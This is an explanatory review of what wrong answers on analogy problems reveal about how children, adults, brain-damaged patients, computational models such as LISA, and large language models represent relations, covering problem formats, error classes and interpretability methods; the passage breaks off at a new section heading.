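# What analogy errors reveal about how people and AI models represent relations

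## Analogy problems, abstract relations and the three kinds of error

An analogy is a comparison based on shared relations. In her encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) treats it as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds in both cases, however different the related items are. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. The comparison is no weaker because batteries are usually small and reservoirs enormous.

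Psychologists have long used analogy problems to measure the ability to reason about unfamiliar things, and they have studied the wrong answers nearly as closely as the right ones. People who fail tend to make one of a few kinds of error, and the kind of error is a clue to how they were trying to solve the problem. Researchers now give the same problems to large language models, AI systems trained on text to predict what comes next. They hope to learn from a model's errors whether it represents a relation, such as "lives in" or "is the opposite of", separately from the items that the relation connects.

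Every analogy problem has a source, the example pair or scene that shows the relation, and a target, the new case where the solver must apply it. In "A is to B as C is to D", A and B are the source, C and D are the target, and D is the answer the solver must find.

### Six problem formats

That layout is the four-term problem. Gentner's example is "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ?", where people tend to choose "fox".

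Letter-string problems, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s, use letters instead of words. If *ab* changes to *ac*, what does *gh* change to? Most people answer *gi*. Because these problems require almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues chose them to study children, adults and models in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024).

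A matrix problem is a grid, usually three by three, with the last cell empty. The best-known set, Raven's Progressive Matrices, uses geometric figures. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) uses digits instead, so that a text-only model can take the test. If the rows are 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 followed by a blank, the answer is 7, by a progression rule. The other two basic rules are constant (one digit repeats along the row or column) and distribution-of-3 (the same three digits appear in every row, in a different order).

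In a scene problem, the source and target are pictures. One might show a dog chasing a cat and the other a boy chasing a girl. The experimenter points to the cat, and the solver has to find the girl, because the cat and the girl are both being chased. Richland, Morrison and Holyoak, in *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning* (2006), made some of these problems harder by adding an object to the second picture that looked like the one the experimenter had pointed to, such as a cat sitting off to one side.

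Story problems compare whole stories. In one that Webb and colleagues borrowed from Gentner's work, a hawk called Karla gives feathers to a hunter, who stops shooting at her out of gratitude. A story about a country that makes peace with a hostile neighbor by giving it something it needs is a good match, but a story with much the same events is a bad match if the gift doesn't cause the peace.

The simplest format is relational match-to-sample. The solver sees a pair such as AA and must decide whether BB or CD goes with it. BB is correct because both pairs consist of two identical items, even though they share no items. Kroupin and Carey (2022) note in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning* that American adults find this extremely easy, while children under about five fail it and most animals fail it even after tens of thousands of rewarded trials.

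### Attributes, relations and roles

Structure-mapping theory is the standard account of what these problems have in common. Gentner (1983) set it out in *Structure-Mapping* using notation from logic. An attribute is a predicate that takes one argument, as in LARGE(x) or YELLOW(x). A relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Gentner calls a relation higher-order if it takes other relations as arguments, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)].

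In this theory, people interpret an analogy by pairing objects in the source with objects in the target, discarding the objects' attributes and trying to keep the relations between them. When someone compares the atom to the solar system, the nucleus is paired with the sun and the electron with a planet. The relation REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) carries over to the atom, but the attribute YELLOW(sun) is discarded. The theory also has to explain how people choose among relations, because the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and only the difference in mass belongs in the analogy. Under Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer relations that form a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit, so that changing one changes the others, and temperature is not part of that system.

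Overall resemblance is the wrong measure of an analogy, as arithmetic shows. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters. Gentner uses the term "mere-appearance match" for the opposite case, in which two things share attributes but not relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun.

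There is some evidence that the distinction affects how well people solve these problems. On the two-rule digit matrices of Webb and colleagues, undergraduates' odds of answering correctly were less than half as high when the problem included a progression rule. A progression requires comparing one digit with the next, whereas a constant rule requires only noticing which digit is there.

A relation also has roles, and the items that occupy them are its fillers. In "the dog chases the cat", the dog fills the role of chaser and the cat the role of chased. Livins, Spivey and Doumas (2015), in *Varying variation*, stress that roles are independent of their fillers. Chasing has a meaning apart from dogs and cats, and an octopus or a political campaign could also chase something. Their paper also gives an example of a cross-mapping, a problem in which similar-looking items play different roles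 in the source and target. On the left a circle sits above a square, and on the right a square sits above a circle. Matching by appearance pairs the two circles, whereas matching by role pairs the left circle with the right square because both are on top.

### The steps of solving a problem

Robert Sternberg proposed in 1977 that people solve four-term analogy problems in five steps, which he called encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. Take "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to ?". The solver first encodes the items by recognizing each one and recalling what they know about it. They then infer the relation between A (dog) and B (doghouse): a doghouse is the shelter people build for a dog. Next, they map A to C (chicken), which puts the chicken in the dog's role. They apply the relation by looking for the shelter people build for a chicken, and then respond "coop".

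In the last two steps, the solver may have to suppress a wrong answer. *A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning* (Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2004) describes the problem "black is to white as noisy is to ?", with "quiet" and "noisier" as the options. If "noisy" brings "noisier" to mind more readily than "quiet", the solver has to suppress "noisier" to answer correctly.

People may not go through the steps in that order. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a review for researchers in language technology, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) point out that the component processes depend on one another and may run at the same time. The inference step is particularly difficult because any two things are related in many ways. For example, a dog sleeps in a doghouse and is also smaller than it.

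Thibaut, French and Vezneva (2010), in *Cognitive load and semantic analogies*, therefore describe solving as a search, in which the solver moves back and forth between the two pairs until a relation fits both. They were testing a rival theory, in which the first pair directly evokes the relation and the solver simply applies it to C. If that were right, they reasoned, the number of tempting wrong options should hardly matter once a child understands the relation. They tested 41 four- and five-year-olds and excluded every trial on which the child could not explain how the pairs went together. Scores still fell when the number of tempting options rose from one to three, but the drop was clear only when the paired items were weakly associated (such as child and bed, rather than cow and milk). This is decent evidence against a strict one-way sequence, at least in young children. The five steps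 remain useful as a list of what a solver has to do, whatever the order.

### What counts as an abstract relation

A system has an "abstract" relation, as the term is used here, if its representation of the relation is the same across fillers and works on new fillers, and if changing that representation changes the system's answer.

An earlier paper by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), formalizes the first test as conceptual invariance. For a concept such as "antonym", X is the set of all inputs that express it, and T is the set of transformations that change an input's surface but not its concept, such as by switching the language or the layout of the question. A representation f is invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every x in X and t in T. Real networks never satisfy this exactly, so researchers measure how similar the representations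 are.

A correct answer alone passes none of the three tests. "Coop" answers a single problem, so it can't show that anything stays constant across different fillers. Chickens and coops are already familiar, and no one has changed the relation to see whether the answer changes with it. The solver may simply know that chickens go with coops.

Thibaut and colleagues describe a study in which Usha Goswami and Ann Brown gave children problems such as "bird is to nest as dog is to ?", with pictures of a doghouse, a bone, a cat and another dog to choose from. In a control condition, the children saw only the dog and the four options, and were asked which one went with the dog. They picked the analogical answer about as often as the other associated pictures. Some correct answers in the main condition could therefore have come from choosing something that goes with a dog, without working out the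 analogy.

Ordinary matching tasks carry a similar risk. Honeybees and ten-month-old infants can learn to pick the option identical to a sample, which looks like a grasp of sameness. Kroupin and Carey argue that they could succeed with a simpler procedure, storing the sample and then seeking it. Nothing in that procedure represents "same". Matching AA to BB, however, requires comparing the sameness of one pair with that of another.

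*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) provides the most direct demonstration in neural networks. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on sequences that follow either an ABA or an ABB pattern. Each network was given one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the third. In some training sets each token could fill either role, while in others each token appeared only as A or only as B. Both kinds of training led to near-perfect accuracy on new problems like those used in training. Li and Webb then replaced the networks' internal signal for one role with the signal for the other. The swap changed the answer to the one the opposite rule would give 98% of the time in networks trained on tokens that could fill either role, but almost never in networks trained on tokens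 with fixed roles. Only the first group was using a representation of the role, although both groups had scored equally well.

They also reversed the tokens' roles at test time. Networks trained with fixed roles failed if their vocabulary had just 100 tokens, but those with larger vocabularies succeeded however rigid the roles had been in training. Success on rearranged items and sensitivity to an internal swap may not always occur together, so there is good reason to run both tests.

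### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are the model's internal activity. The model updates them in stages called layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from other tokens to the current one and add their output to its numbers.

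Probing means training a simple classifier to read information, such as which role a token fills, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can use activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) illustrates this with antonyms. The clean prompt pairs hot with cold and big with small, then gives "clean" without an answer. The corrupted prompt pairs house with cold and eagle with small, which destroys the pattern. The researchers copy one attention head's average activity from clean runs into the corrupted run. If the probability of "dirty" goes up, that head helps to produce the answer.

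The same paper shows why the first and third tests of an abstract relation need separate measurements. Using seven relations and prompts in different languages and layouts, the researchers ranked every head twice, once by its causal effect under patching and once by how consistently it represented the relation across formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings hardly overlapped. One of the four models had no shared heads, two had one each, and the fourth had four. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the lesson about method still holds. A model may have a stable representation of "opposite" that is not the main driver of its answers.

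A more recent paper, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), examines how models, including Google's Gemma-3-27B, represent roles and fillers in family trees. A model might attach relations to each name, so that its representation of Eve includes "has mother Daisy". Or it might store the tree's structure separately from the names and then bind names to positions in it. The researchers built a composite of internal activity for which these two possibilities predicted different answers. From the composite, the model could recover that Eve's mother was Alice, but not that Eve's mother was Daisy. Alice was Beth's mother in the comparison tree, so Eve's name had taken over Beth's role, as the second possibility predicts.

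### The three classes of error

The correct answer to "Dog is to doghouse as chicken is to ?" is "coop", and the wrong answers fall into three classes.

A surface mapping is an answer chosen because it resembles, or is associated with, an item in the problem. The classic case is "egg", which Stevenson and colleagues cite as the sort of reply young children fall back on when an analogy is hard for them. Such replies become rarer with the relational shift, the change in childhood from matching by appearance to matching by relation. Source perseveration is carrying material given in the problem, usually from the source, into the answer unchanged, which here would give "doghouse". In a relational substitution, the solver applies the wrong relation or only part of the right one. "Chick" would be an example if the solver had settled on "is the parent of". "Nest" would be another, because it keeps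 the idea of a home but drops the idea that people built it.

Test designers often include a lure, a wrong option meant to attract one particular kind of error. In the study by Thibaut and colleagues, some problems had one wrong option associated with C and two unrelated to it. Children chose the associated option in 81% or 82% of their errors, compared with the third expected by chance.

The same wrong answer can have different causes. A solver who says "egg" to the doghouse problem may have made a surface mapping, choosing the first thing that chickens bring to mind, or a relational substitution, applying a real relation that is wrong for this problem. That relation could be "produces", which makes "egg" the correct answer to another problem in that same study, "cow is to milk as hen is to ?". You can't tell from the answer alone which error the solver made. The same ambiguity arises in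 a problem Morrison and colleagues used, "play is to game as give is to ?", where the correct option is "party" and the lure is "take". A solver might choose "take" because it is strongly associated with "give", or because they applied the relation "opposite of". Telling such causes apart takes specially designed problems.

The three labels also cover categories that have different names in different studies. Researchers call errors of the first class "associative", "semantic", "thematic" or "featural", those of the second copying, duplication or repetition, and those of the third partial or incorrect rules. Gentner (1995), for example, describes five-year-olds who completed "bicycle is to handlebars as ship is to ?" with a thematic associate, a seagull, while older children chose the rudder. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large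 Language Models* (2024), sorted letter-string errors by hand into alternate rules, incorrect rules, "wrong" and "completely wrong". *Towards Learning to Reason* (2024), a study of matrix problems, has a category called "short constant", for a model that repeats the value just before the blank.

| Class | Study | Its own term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mapping | Thibaut and colleagues | semantic error | "bone" for "bird is to nest as dog is to ?" |
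| Surface mapping | Gentner | thematic associate | "seagull" for "ship" |
| Surface mapping | Morrison and colleagues | featural match | the similar-looking object in the second picture |
| Source perseveration | Stevenson and colleagues | Copy rule | *gh* left as *gh* |
| Source perseveration | Stevenson and colleagues | Literal rule | *ab* to *acc*, so *gh* to *gcc* (expected: *gii*) |
| Source perseveration | *Towards Learning to Reason* | short constant | the second value in the last row, repeated |
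| Relational substitution | Stevenson and colleagues | One rule | *ghh*, with the doubling but not the step to the next letter |
| Relational substitution | *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* | incorrect rule | a different transformation from the one shown |
| Relational substitution | *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning* | relational error | an object from the right relation in the wrong role |

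Some of these placements are debatable, especially that of the literal rule. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *lmn* should become *lmo*, and a solver who answers *lmd* has copied the *d* from the source. But "replace the last letter with *d*" is also a rule that fits the source, and Petersen and colleagues call such answers literal but valid. The placement of the short constant is also debatable, because it copies from the target's own row rather than from the source, and it could equally be a constant rule applied where the problem called for arithmetic.

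Many errors don't fit any of the defined classes. In the letter-string study by Stevenson and colleagues, 23% of all the children's answers went into a leftover category called "Other rule", compared with 7% for partial and incorrect rules combined. An error profile, which gives the share of a solver's wrong answers in each class, therefore needs a class for unexplained errors, and that class may be the largest.

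## What wrong answers have shown about analogy in people

Psychologists collect error profiles because they can't infer from a score how someone solved a problem. Two theories may predict the same number of correct answers but different wrong ones, in which case psychologists can use the errors to choose between them. For example, young children may fail analogies because they don't know the relations involved, or because they know the relations but can't resist a tempting wrong answer, called a lure. Both explanations predict low scores on a test full of lures, but removing the lures should raise scores only if the second is correct.

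The strength of this inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed errors under one theory divided by their probability under the other. When both theories predict the errors equally well, the ratio is 1 and the errors don't favor either theory. The comparison covers only theories that someone has thought of, so a third one may fit just as well.

### Errors on Raven's matrices

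The inference assumes that people choose wrong answers for a reason rather than guessing. Kunda, Soulières and colleagues (2016), in *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test*, make that assumption but correct for guessing. The test has 60 problems with 372 wrong options, which the researchers sorted into four types. A repetition copies a cell next to the blank. A difference option stands out from the rest, for instance because it is solid black or more complex than anything in the grid. A wrong-principle option arbitrarily copies, combines or transforms pieces of the grid. An incomplete correlate is nearly right, for example with the correct shape but the wrong texture.

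Repetitions are a form of source perseveration. Incomplete correlates and most wrong-principle options are relational substitutions, but the wrong-principle type also includes exact copies of cells farther from the blank. Difference options don't fit any of the three classes.

Two coders went through the test twice. On the first pass, they saw whole problems with no answers marked and classified each option by its relation to the grid. On the second, they saw only the options, with the correct one marked, and looked for near misses. They agreed on 82% of the options each time. The kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 for the first pass and 0.67 for the second. After the coders discussed their disagreements and tightened the criteria, agreement rose to 95% and 98%.

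That is good reliability, though it comes from only two people, who had negotiated their codes. It also doesn't show that the labels identify what caused the errors. Of the 372 wrong options, 130 qualified both as a near miss and as one of the other types, and the researchers used fixed rules to choose the label. For example, they always counted a copy of a neighboring cell as a repetition, even if it was only one feature away from the correct answer. Someone who had worked out most of the problem and then picked that option would be recorded as making a repetition error.

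The options on offer also limit the errors people can make. On one problem every wrong option is of the difference type, so a difference error there means nothing. Kunda and colleagues therefore compare each group with a random guesser. Let g_i be the number of errors a group made on problem i, g_ti the number of those that were of type t, and p_ti the share of that problem's wrong options that are of type t. The group's bias toward type t is

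D_t = Σ_i (g_ti − g_i × p_ti) / Σ_i g_i

Suppose ten people get a problem wrong, and two of its seven wrong options are repetitions. If they were guessing among the wrong options, about 2.9 of them would choose a repetition on average. If six chose one, the surplus is about 3.1.

To see what errors a known mechanism produces, the researchers used ASTI, a program they had written to solve matrices using images alone. ASTI looks for a transformation, such as a rotation or the addition of one figure to another, that links the cells in a complete row or column. It then applies that transformation to the incomplete row or column and picks the option most similar to the result. The full program solves 50 of the 60 problems, which leaves only ten errors to study, so the researchers disabled different combinations of its abilities, such as reading columns or rotating figures. This produced 96 versions,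 which scored between 15 and 50 and which the researchers treated as separate test-takers.

As a group, the versions of ASTI made more repetition errors and fewer difference errors than random guessing would produce, because ASTI builds its predicted answer mostly from the cells next to the blank. Psychologists usually attribute people's repetition errors to perseveration or to the influence of what the person has just seen. ASTI makes the same errors because of the material it works from, so a repetition error is not by itself evidence of a failure to disengage from the source.

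An earlier paper, *Methods for Classifying Errors on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* (Kunda, Soulières and colleagues, 2013), shows that test-takers with equal scores can make different kinds of errors. The researchers compared 38 typically developing children, 38 autistic children and 38 versions of the ASTI program, matched so that each group averaged about 38 correct answers. The program's errors were distributed differently from those of either group of children (p < 0.001). The two groups of children did not differ detectably (p = 0.60), even though earlier research had suggested that autistic people rely more on visual strategies for these problems. Similar error profiles are therefore only weak evidence that two groups use the same process, although different profiles are evidence that their processes differ.

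### Patients with frontal or temporal damage

Brain damage allows a more demanding test, because researchers can predict from its location which process should fail. Morrison and colleagues studied people with frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a group of dementias that mainly affects the frontal lobes in some patients and the front of the temporal lobes in others. They expected frontal damage to weaken working memory and inhibition (the ability to hold back a response), and temporal damage to erode knowledge of what words and things mean.

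In the first experiment, seven frontal patients, six temporal patients and eight healthy people of similar age and education looked at ten pairs of pictures. In a typical pair, a man restrains a dog in the top picture and a tree restrains a dog in the bottom picture, which also shows a boy. The experimenter pointed to the man and asked which object in the bottom picture "goes with" him. The tree has the same role as the man, while the boy looks like him.

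Both groups of patients chose fewer relational matches than the healthy group (p < 0.001 for frontal patients, p = 0.001 for temporal patients) and more matches by appearance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.007). Frontal and temporal damage thus produced the same error. Some of these choices may not have been errors, since the participants got no practice problems and no one told them which kind of match to look for.

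Frontal patients tended to succeed when the relational match was in the same position as the object in the top picture or looked somewhat like it, which left them less to inhibit. The temporal patients' successes were spread more evenly across the problems.

The second experiment used 24 four-term problems with two options each. To measure how tempting each lure was, the researchers had 150 students rate how strongly the C term was associated with each option. They standardized the ratings and subtracted the lure's rating from the correct answer's. The difference is negative when the lure has the stronger association, as "take" does in the "play is to game" problem described earlier. Because every error on a two-option problem is a choice of the lure, the evidence comes from which problems people get wrong.

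Seven frontal patients, five temporal patients and ten healthy people took part. Both patient groups made more errors than the healthy group (p = 0.003 for frontal patients, p < 0.001 for temporal patients). Frontal patients had an extra deficit on problems where the lure had the stronger association (p = 0.04). Temporal patients did worse on all the problems, with no sign of an extra deficit when the lure had the stronger association. The researchers had predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing, but it rests on twelve patients and a p-value not far below 0.05.

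### How LISA solves an analogy

Morrison and colleagues then tried to reproduce the two patterns by damaging a computer model called LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), which John Hummel and Keith Holyoak developed. LISA is a network of simple units, but unlike most such networks, it explicitly represents who fills which role.

That step is called binding, and LISA does it by timing. To represent the statement that a prince becomes a king, LISA fires the units for the features of a prince (person, male, royal) together with the units for the role of the starting state. It then fires the units for "king" together with the units for the end state, and the two pairs keep alternating. If a king becomes a prince, the same units fire, but "king" now fires with the starting state and "prince" with the end state. Only a few pairs can alternate without overlapping, which gives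 the model a limited working memory.

LISA next maps one case onto the other. It activates the first case, called the driver, and the activity spreads through shared feature units to similar material in the second, called the recipient. *Analogy, explanation, and proof* gives an example in which ministers prefer Coke in the driver and a person prefers a product in the recipient. "Ministers" fires together with the role of the one who prefers. The features of that role excite the same role in the recipient, where "person" fills it, so "person" starts to fire in time with "ministers". LISA strengthens the connection between units that are active together, and this mapping connection records that the ministers correspond to the person. Correspondences learned early influence later ones.

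Activity also spreads to irrelevant material, so LISA needs inhibition. Units in the recipient inhibit one another, so a well-supported item can suppress its competitors. Inhibition also helps select what enters working memory and keeps the bindings there separate. Finally, it makes mapping connections compete, so each item tends to map to only one other.

For the verbal problems, the driver was the relation between A and B. The recipient was long-term memory, which held statements linking C to the correct answer by that same relation and statements linking C to the lure by a different one. The researchers represented a stronger association with more statements. When association favored the correct answer, four statements supported it and two supported the lure. These numbers were reversed when association favored the lure, and in balanced problems each option had three. LISA's answer was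 whichever option became more active.

The researchers imitated temporal damage by raising the share of lost connections between units and their meanings from 0.1 to 0.75. They imitated frontal damage by cutting inhibition in the recipient from 1.0 to 0.4 and the learning rate for mapping connections from 0.9 to 0.4. Over 40 runs per problem type, the version with temporal damage did worse on every type, and the version with frontal damage did worst where the lure had the stronger association. Neither frontal change was enough on its own.

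So even within LISA, weak inhibition doesn't fully explain why frontal patients choose lures, because the model must also be slow to learn which items correspond. But the researchers chose the settings to represent the damage they had in mind, and they compared only the general shape of the results. The simulation shows that these two impairments together can produce the errors, but other explanations remain possible.

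### A different model with the same errors

Kollias and McClelland (2013), in *Context, cortex, and associations*, offered another explanation. They trained a neural network on pairs of items and the relation between them, such as pig and boar with "domesticated form of". The network has one group of units for each of the two items and one for the relation, all connected through a hidden group. It does not use timing to bind roles to fillers, and it was not trained on analogy problems.

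Kollias and McClelland simulated temporal damage by deleting a fraction of the network's learned connections, and performance fell overall. They assumed that the frontal lobes keep A and B active while the solver looks for a relation between C and each option, so they simulated frontal damage by letting A and B fade. In "pig is to boar as dog is to ?", with "wolf" and "cat" as the options, nothing favors "wolf" once "pig" and "boar" have faded, and "cat" has the stronger association with "dog". With A and B faded, associations dominated the network's answers, as they had in the frontal patients.

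Both models therefore predict the errors that Morrison and colleagues found, but for different reasons. In LISA, frontal patients can't suppress the lure or learn the correspondences quickly enough, while in the newer network they lose track of the source. The patients' errors alone can't show which model is right. A better test would be to remind patients of the relation between A and B just before they answer. That should help a lot if they have lost track of it, and less if they can't suppress the lure.

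The errors also do not show whether people represent relations separately from items. Both models have dedicated units for relations, so this separation is an assumption built into them.

### Which abilities go with which errors

In *Associative Errors in Children's Analogical Reasoning*, Tirre (1983) studied the causes of surface mapping by looking at differences between children. The 112 American fifth graders in the study took a test of 68 verbal analogies. Half of the problems had a lure strongly associated with the third term, as "milk" is with "cow" in "dog is to puppy as cow is to ?". Tirre counted errors on these problems as associative and errors on the other half, which had no such lure, as non-associative.

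The children also took tests of vocabulary, memory for strings of digits and skill at finding relations between words. Another test measured semantic flexibility, the ability to find a word's second meaning, as when "fire" means "shoot". For each kind of error, the table shows how much of the variation between children these abilities explained.

| Ability | Associative errors | Non-associative errors |
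|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 30.2% | 43.1% |
| Memory for digits | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Semantic flexibility | 4.5% | no significant share |
| Finding relations | 4.3% | 11.9% |

Working memory mattered significantly more for associative errors than for non-associative errors (p < 0.05). Vocabulary and skill at finding relations seemed to matter more for non-associative errors, but those differences fell just short of significance. The two error scores shared 46% of their variance, so children who made many errors of one kind tended to make many of the other. Together, these results give modest support to the idea that the two kinds of error have different causes.

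Tirre also listed possible reasons for a single associative error. The child may not know the words, may think about them too superficially, or may be stuck on one meaning. Limited working memory may leave only a vague idea of how A and B are related, so that the child accepts any strong link between C and an option. The child may also fail to carry the relation over to C, or may choose carelessly. The data didn't support carelessness as a cause. Tirre couldn't rule out a failure to carry the relation over, because the only test of that skill overlapped too much with the tests of finding relations. Working memory and flexibility together explained only about 14% of the variation in associative errors.

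### Two explanations of the relational shift

The same uncertainty affects the debate over the relational shift. On one view, children start to match by relation once they know enough about the relations. Goswami and Brown argued that children fail "bicycle is to handlebars as ship is to ?" because they don't know that rudders steer ships. Children between three and six can solve analogies built on relations they know well. Gentner's version of this view explains why the shift comes at different ages in different subjects, since children learn about some subjects before others.

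On the other view, children get better at analogy because they gain more control over their thinking. Graeme Halford and colleagues proposed that older children can handle more related dimensions at once in working memory. Richland, Morrison and Holyoak added inhibition, which a child needs to reject a wrong answer that looks right.

Thibaut and French (2016), in *Analogical reasoning, control and executive functions*, tested 117 people on four-term picture problems. Each problem had four answer options, which in some problems included a lure related in meaning to C, the third term. They excluded trials on which a child didn't know the relations, as in their study of four- and five-year-olds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers separately for problems built on weakly and strongly associated pairs.

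| Age | Weak pairs, no lure | Weak pairs, lure | Strong pairs, no lure | Strong pairs, lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87 | 49 | 98 | 65 |
| 8 | 94 | 46 | 100 | 64 |
| 13 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 82 |
| Adult | 100 | 97 | 100 | 95 |

The same children did well when there was no lure, so ignorance of the relations can't explain these results. Thibaut, French and Vezneva (2010), in *The development of analogy making in children*, used abstract shapes and colors so that the task required almost no prior knowledge. Children still chose lures, and more often chose ones that shared a feature with C than ones that shared a feature with A or B.

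However, supporters of the knowledge view can point to Kollias and McClelland's undamaged network, which went through its own relational shift without anything like inhibition having to mature. Early in training, the more frequent associations dominated its answers, and later its knowledge of particular relations overrode them. A child who can explain a relation when asked may still know it too weakly to override a strong association, so the check for knowledge is less decisive than it looks.

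The two explanations may also be hard to separate because one contributes to the other. In *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*, Doumas, Morrison and Richland (2018) simulated data from 71 children aged six and seven who had solved geometric analogies in eight sessions over about five months. Some children reasoned by analogy from the start, some never did, and some started during the study. Growth in inhibition over such a short period seemed unlikely to explain these differences, and all the children had had the same practice.

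The simulation paired LISA with DORA, a related model that learns relations from examples. Changing the level of inhibition affected both how well DORA learned relations and how well LISA used them, and together these effects reproduced the three groups' accuracy and error types. If this account is right, a child with weak inhibition will also learn less about relations, so a surface mapping could reflect weak inhibition, limited knowledge of relations, or both.

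The shift is not complete even in adults. In *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*, half of adults' errors were choices of a lure related in meaning to C.

### Where children look

Eye movements, unlike errors, show what happens before the answer. Thibaut and French recorded them during the problems described above and divided each trial into three equal parts. In the first part, adults looked mostly at A and B. Children aged five and eight looked most at C and turned to the options earlier than adults did. At the end of a trial, adults often looked back from C and the options to A and B, as if checking their answer, but five-year-olds did this much less. These differences appeared even when the children answered correctly.

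The recordings also helped separate two explanations of the same wrong answer. A child who picks the lure might search as a successful child does but decide badly at the end, or might search differently from the start. Thibaut and French found that trials ending in an error already differed from successful ones in the first third, with more looks between C and the lure and fewer between C and the correct answer. In the middle third, the error trials also had fewer looks between A and B. In related work, the same researchers predicted from the first third of a trial whether a child would succeed, with about 65% accuracy.

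Thibaut and French conclude that children struggle to set aside the main goal, finding something that goes with C, for long enough to study A and B. This is also a failure of inhibition, but of a goal rather than a lure. The recordings raise a problem for LISA as well. Adults looked first at A and B and then at C and the options, as the model predicts. But people of all ages also compared the correct answer with the lure, and there is no obvious reason in LISA for them to compare a doghouse with a bone.

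Children may look more at an option because they already prefer it, so gaze patterns alone don't prove that neglecting A and B causes errors. In *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks*, Glady, French and Thibaut (2017) therefore changed what children attended to, testing 126 children aged roughly four and a half to six and a half. Showing A and B before the other pictures raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and asking the children to name the relation between A and B raised it from 60% to 65%. Neglecting A and B is thus one cause of the errors, but most of the errors remained.

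In a second experiment, with 46 children, A and B were sometimes the same color, which was irrelevant to the solution. Among children who saw A and B first and named their relation, accuracy was 58% on ordinary problems and 35% on those with the misleading color. Among children who did neither, accuracy was 47% and 46%, so the color made no difference to them. None of the options matched C in color, so a child who had settled on "same color" had to choose something else, and that choice would not have shown that color was the cause.

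## Choosing what looks similar or goes together

A surface mapping can rest on resemblance, as between a frying pan and a cooking pot, or on association, as between a gas burner and a pot. Hanna Kucwaj, Michał Ociepka and Adam Chuderski compared the two kinds of lure in *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*. They gave 26 four-term picture problems to 210 adults aged 18 to 32. One problem was "puddle is to rain boot as hot pot is to ?", where the answer is an oven mitt. Each problem had seven lures.

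| Type of lure | Example | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with C | gas burner | 50% |
| In the same category as C, and somewhat similar in appearance | frying pan | 19% |
| Fits the relation, but not for C | rubber glove | 18% |
| Looks like C, or has any of the first two links or a resemblance to B | basket; umbrella, boot, chess pieces | 14% for all four |

Someone guessing among the seven lures would choose each about 14% of the time, so only the associated lure was chosen far more often than chance. The rubber glove protects hands, but not from heat, so choosing it is a relational substitution rather than a surface mapping. Lures related to B accounted for only 8% of errors. Like the children in the earlier studies, these adults were looking for something that goes with C.

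The participants got only about 10% of the problems wrong, or fewer than three each on average. Individual error rates ranged from 0 to 72%, so a few people who did badly may have made a large share of the errors in this profile.

### Cross-mapped scenes

Resemblance causes more errors in scene problems. Richland, Morrison and Holyoak designed theirs to vary the number of relations to keep track of separately from whether the second picture contained a lookalike, as Krawczyk, Kandalaft and colleagues (2014) explain in *An investigation of reasoning by analogy in schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder*. A scene with one relation might show a dog chasing a cat, while a scene with two might show a dog chasing a cat that is chasing a mouse.

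In some analogy problems, the lookalike is only a bystander, but in a strict cross-mapping it takes part in the action. One problem that Kucwaj and colleagues used shows an elderly man explaining something to a group of students, and then a young man helping an elderly woman along. The elderly man corresponds to the young man because both are leading, but he looks more like the elderly woman.

The same 210 adults got 33% of the cross-mapped scenes wrong, compared with 15% of scenes without a lookalike. In 75% of their errors on the cross-mapped scenes, they chose the lookalike, which was one of three wrong options. Six pairs of pictures appeared twice, once in each order, and only one order produced a cross-mapping. The difference in errors remained, so it didn't come from the pictures' content.

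Adults may find bystander lures easier to ignore, but the evidence is thin. Kucwaj and colleagues cite a study by Krawczyk and colleagues, which used these lures, as finding that lures had no effect on any group. But Krawczyk and colleagues report that their autistic participants were less accurate when a lure was present, and they tested only 43 people.

If some people are more prone to surface mapping than others, those who choose lures in one task should also choose them in the other. Errors on the four-term problems did correlate with lure choices in the scenes (r = 0.38), so the two scores shared about 14% of their variance. But both scores also correlated with performance on Raven's matrices and geometric analogies, neither of which had deliberate lures. When Kucwaj and colleagues controlled for performance on these reasoning tests, the shared variance fell to about 2%.

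The researchers conclude that adults choose lures mainly because they have failed to work out the relation, not because they are easily distracted. That reading is reasonable, but reasoning tests may also require people to reject tempting answers. In that case, controlling for scores on those tests would remove part of the tendency the researchers were looking for. Even the uncorrected correlation is modest, so the number of surface mappings a person makes in one format is a poor guide to the number they will make in another.

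### Answers that people think of themselves

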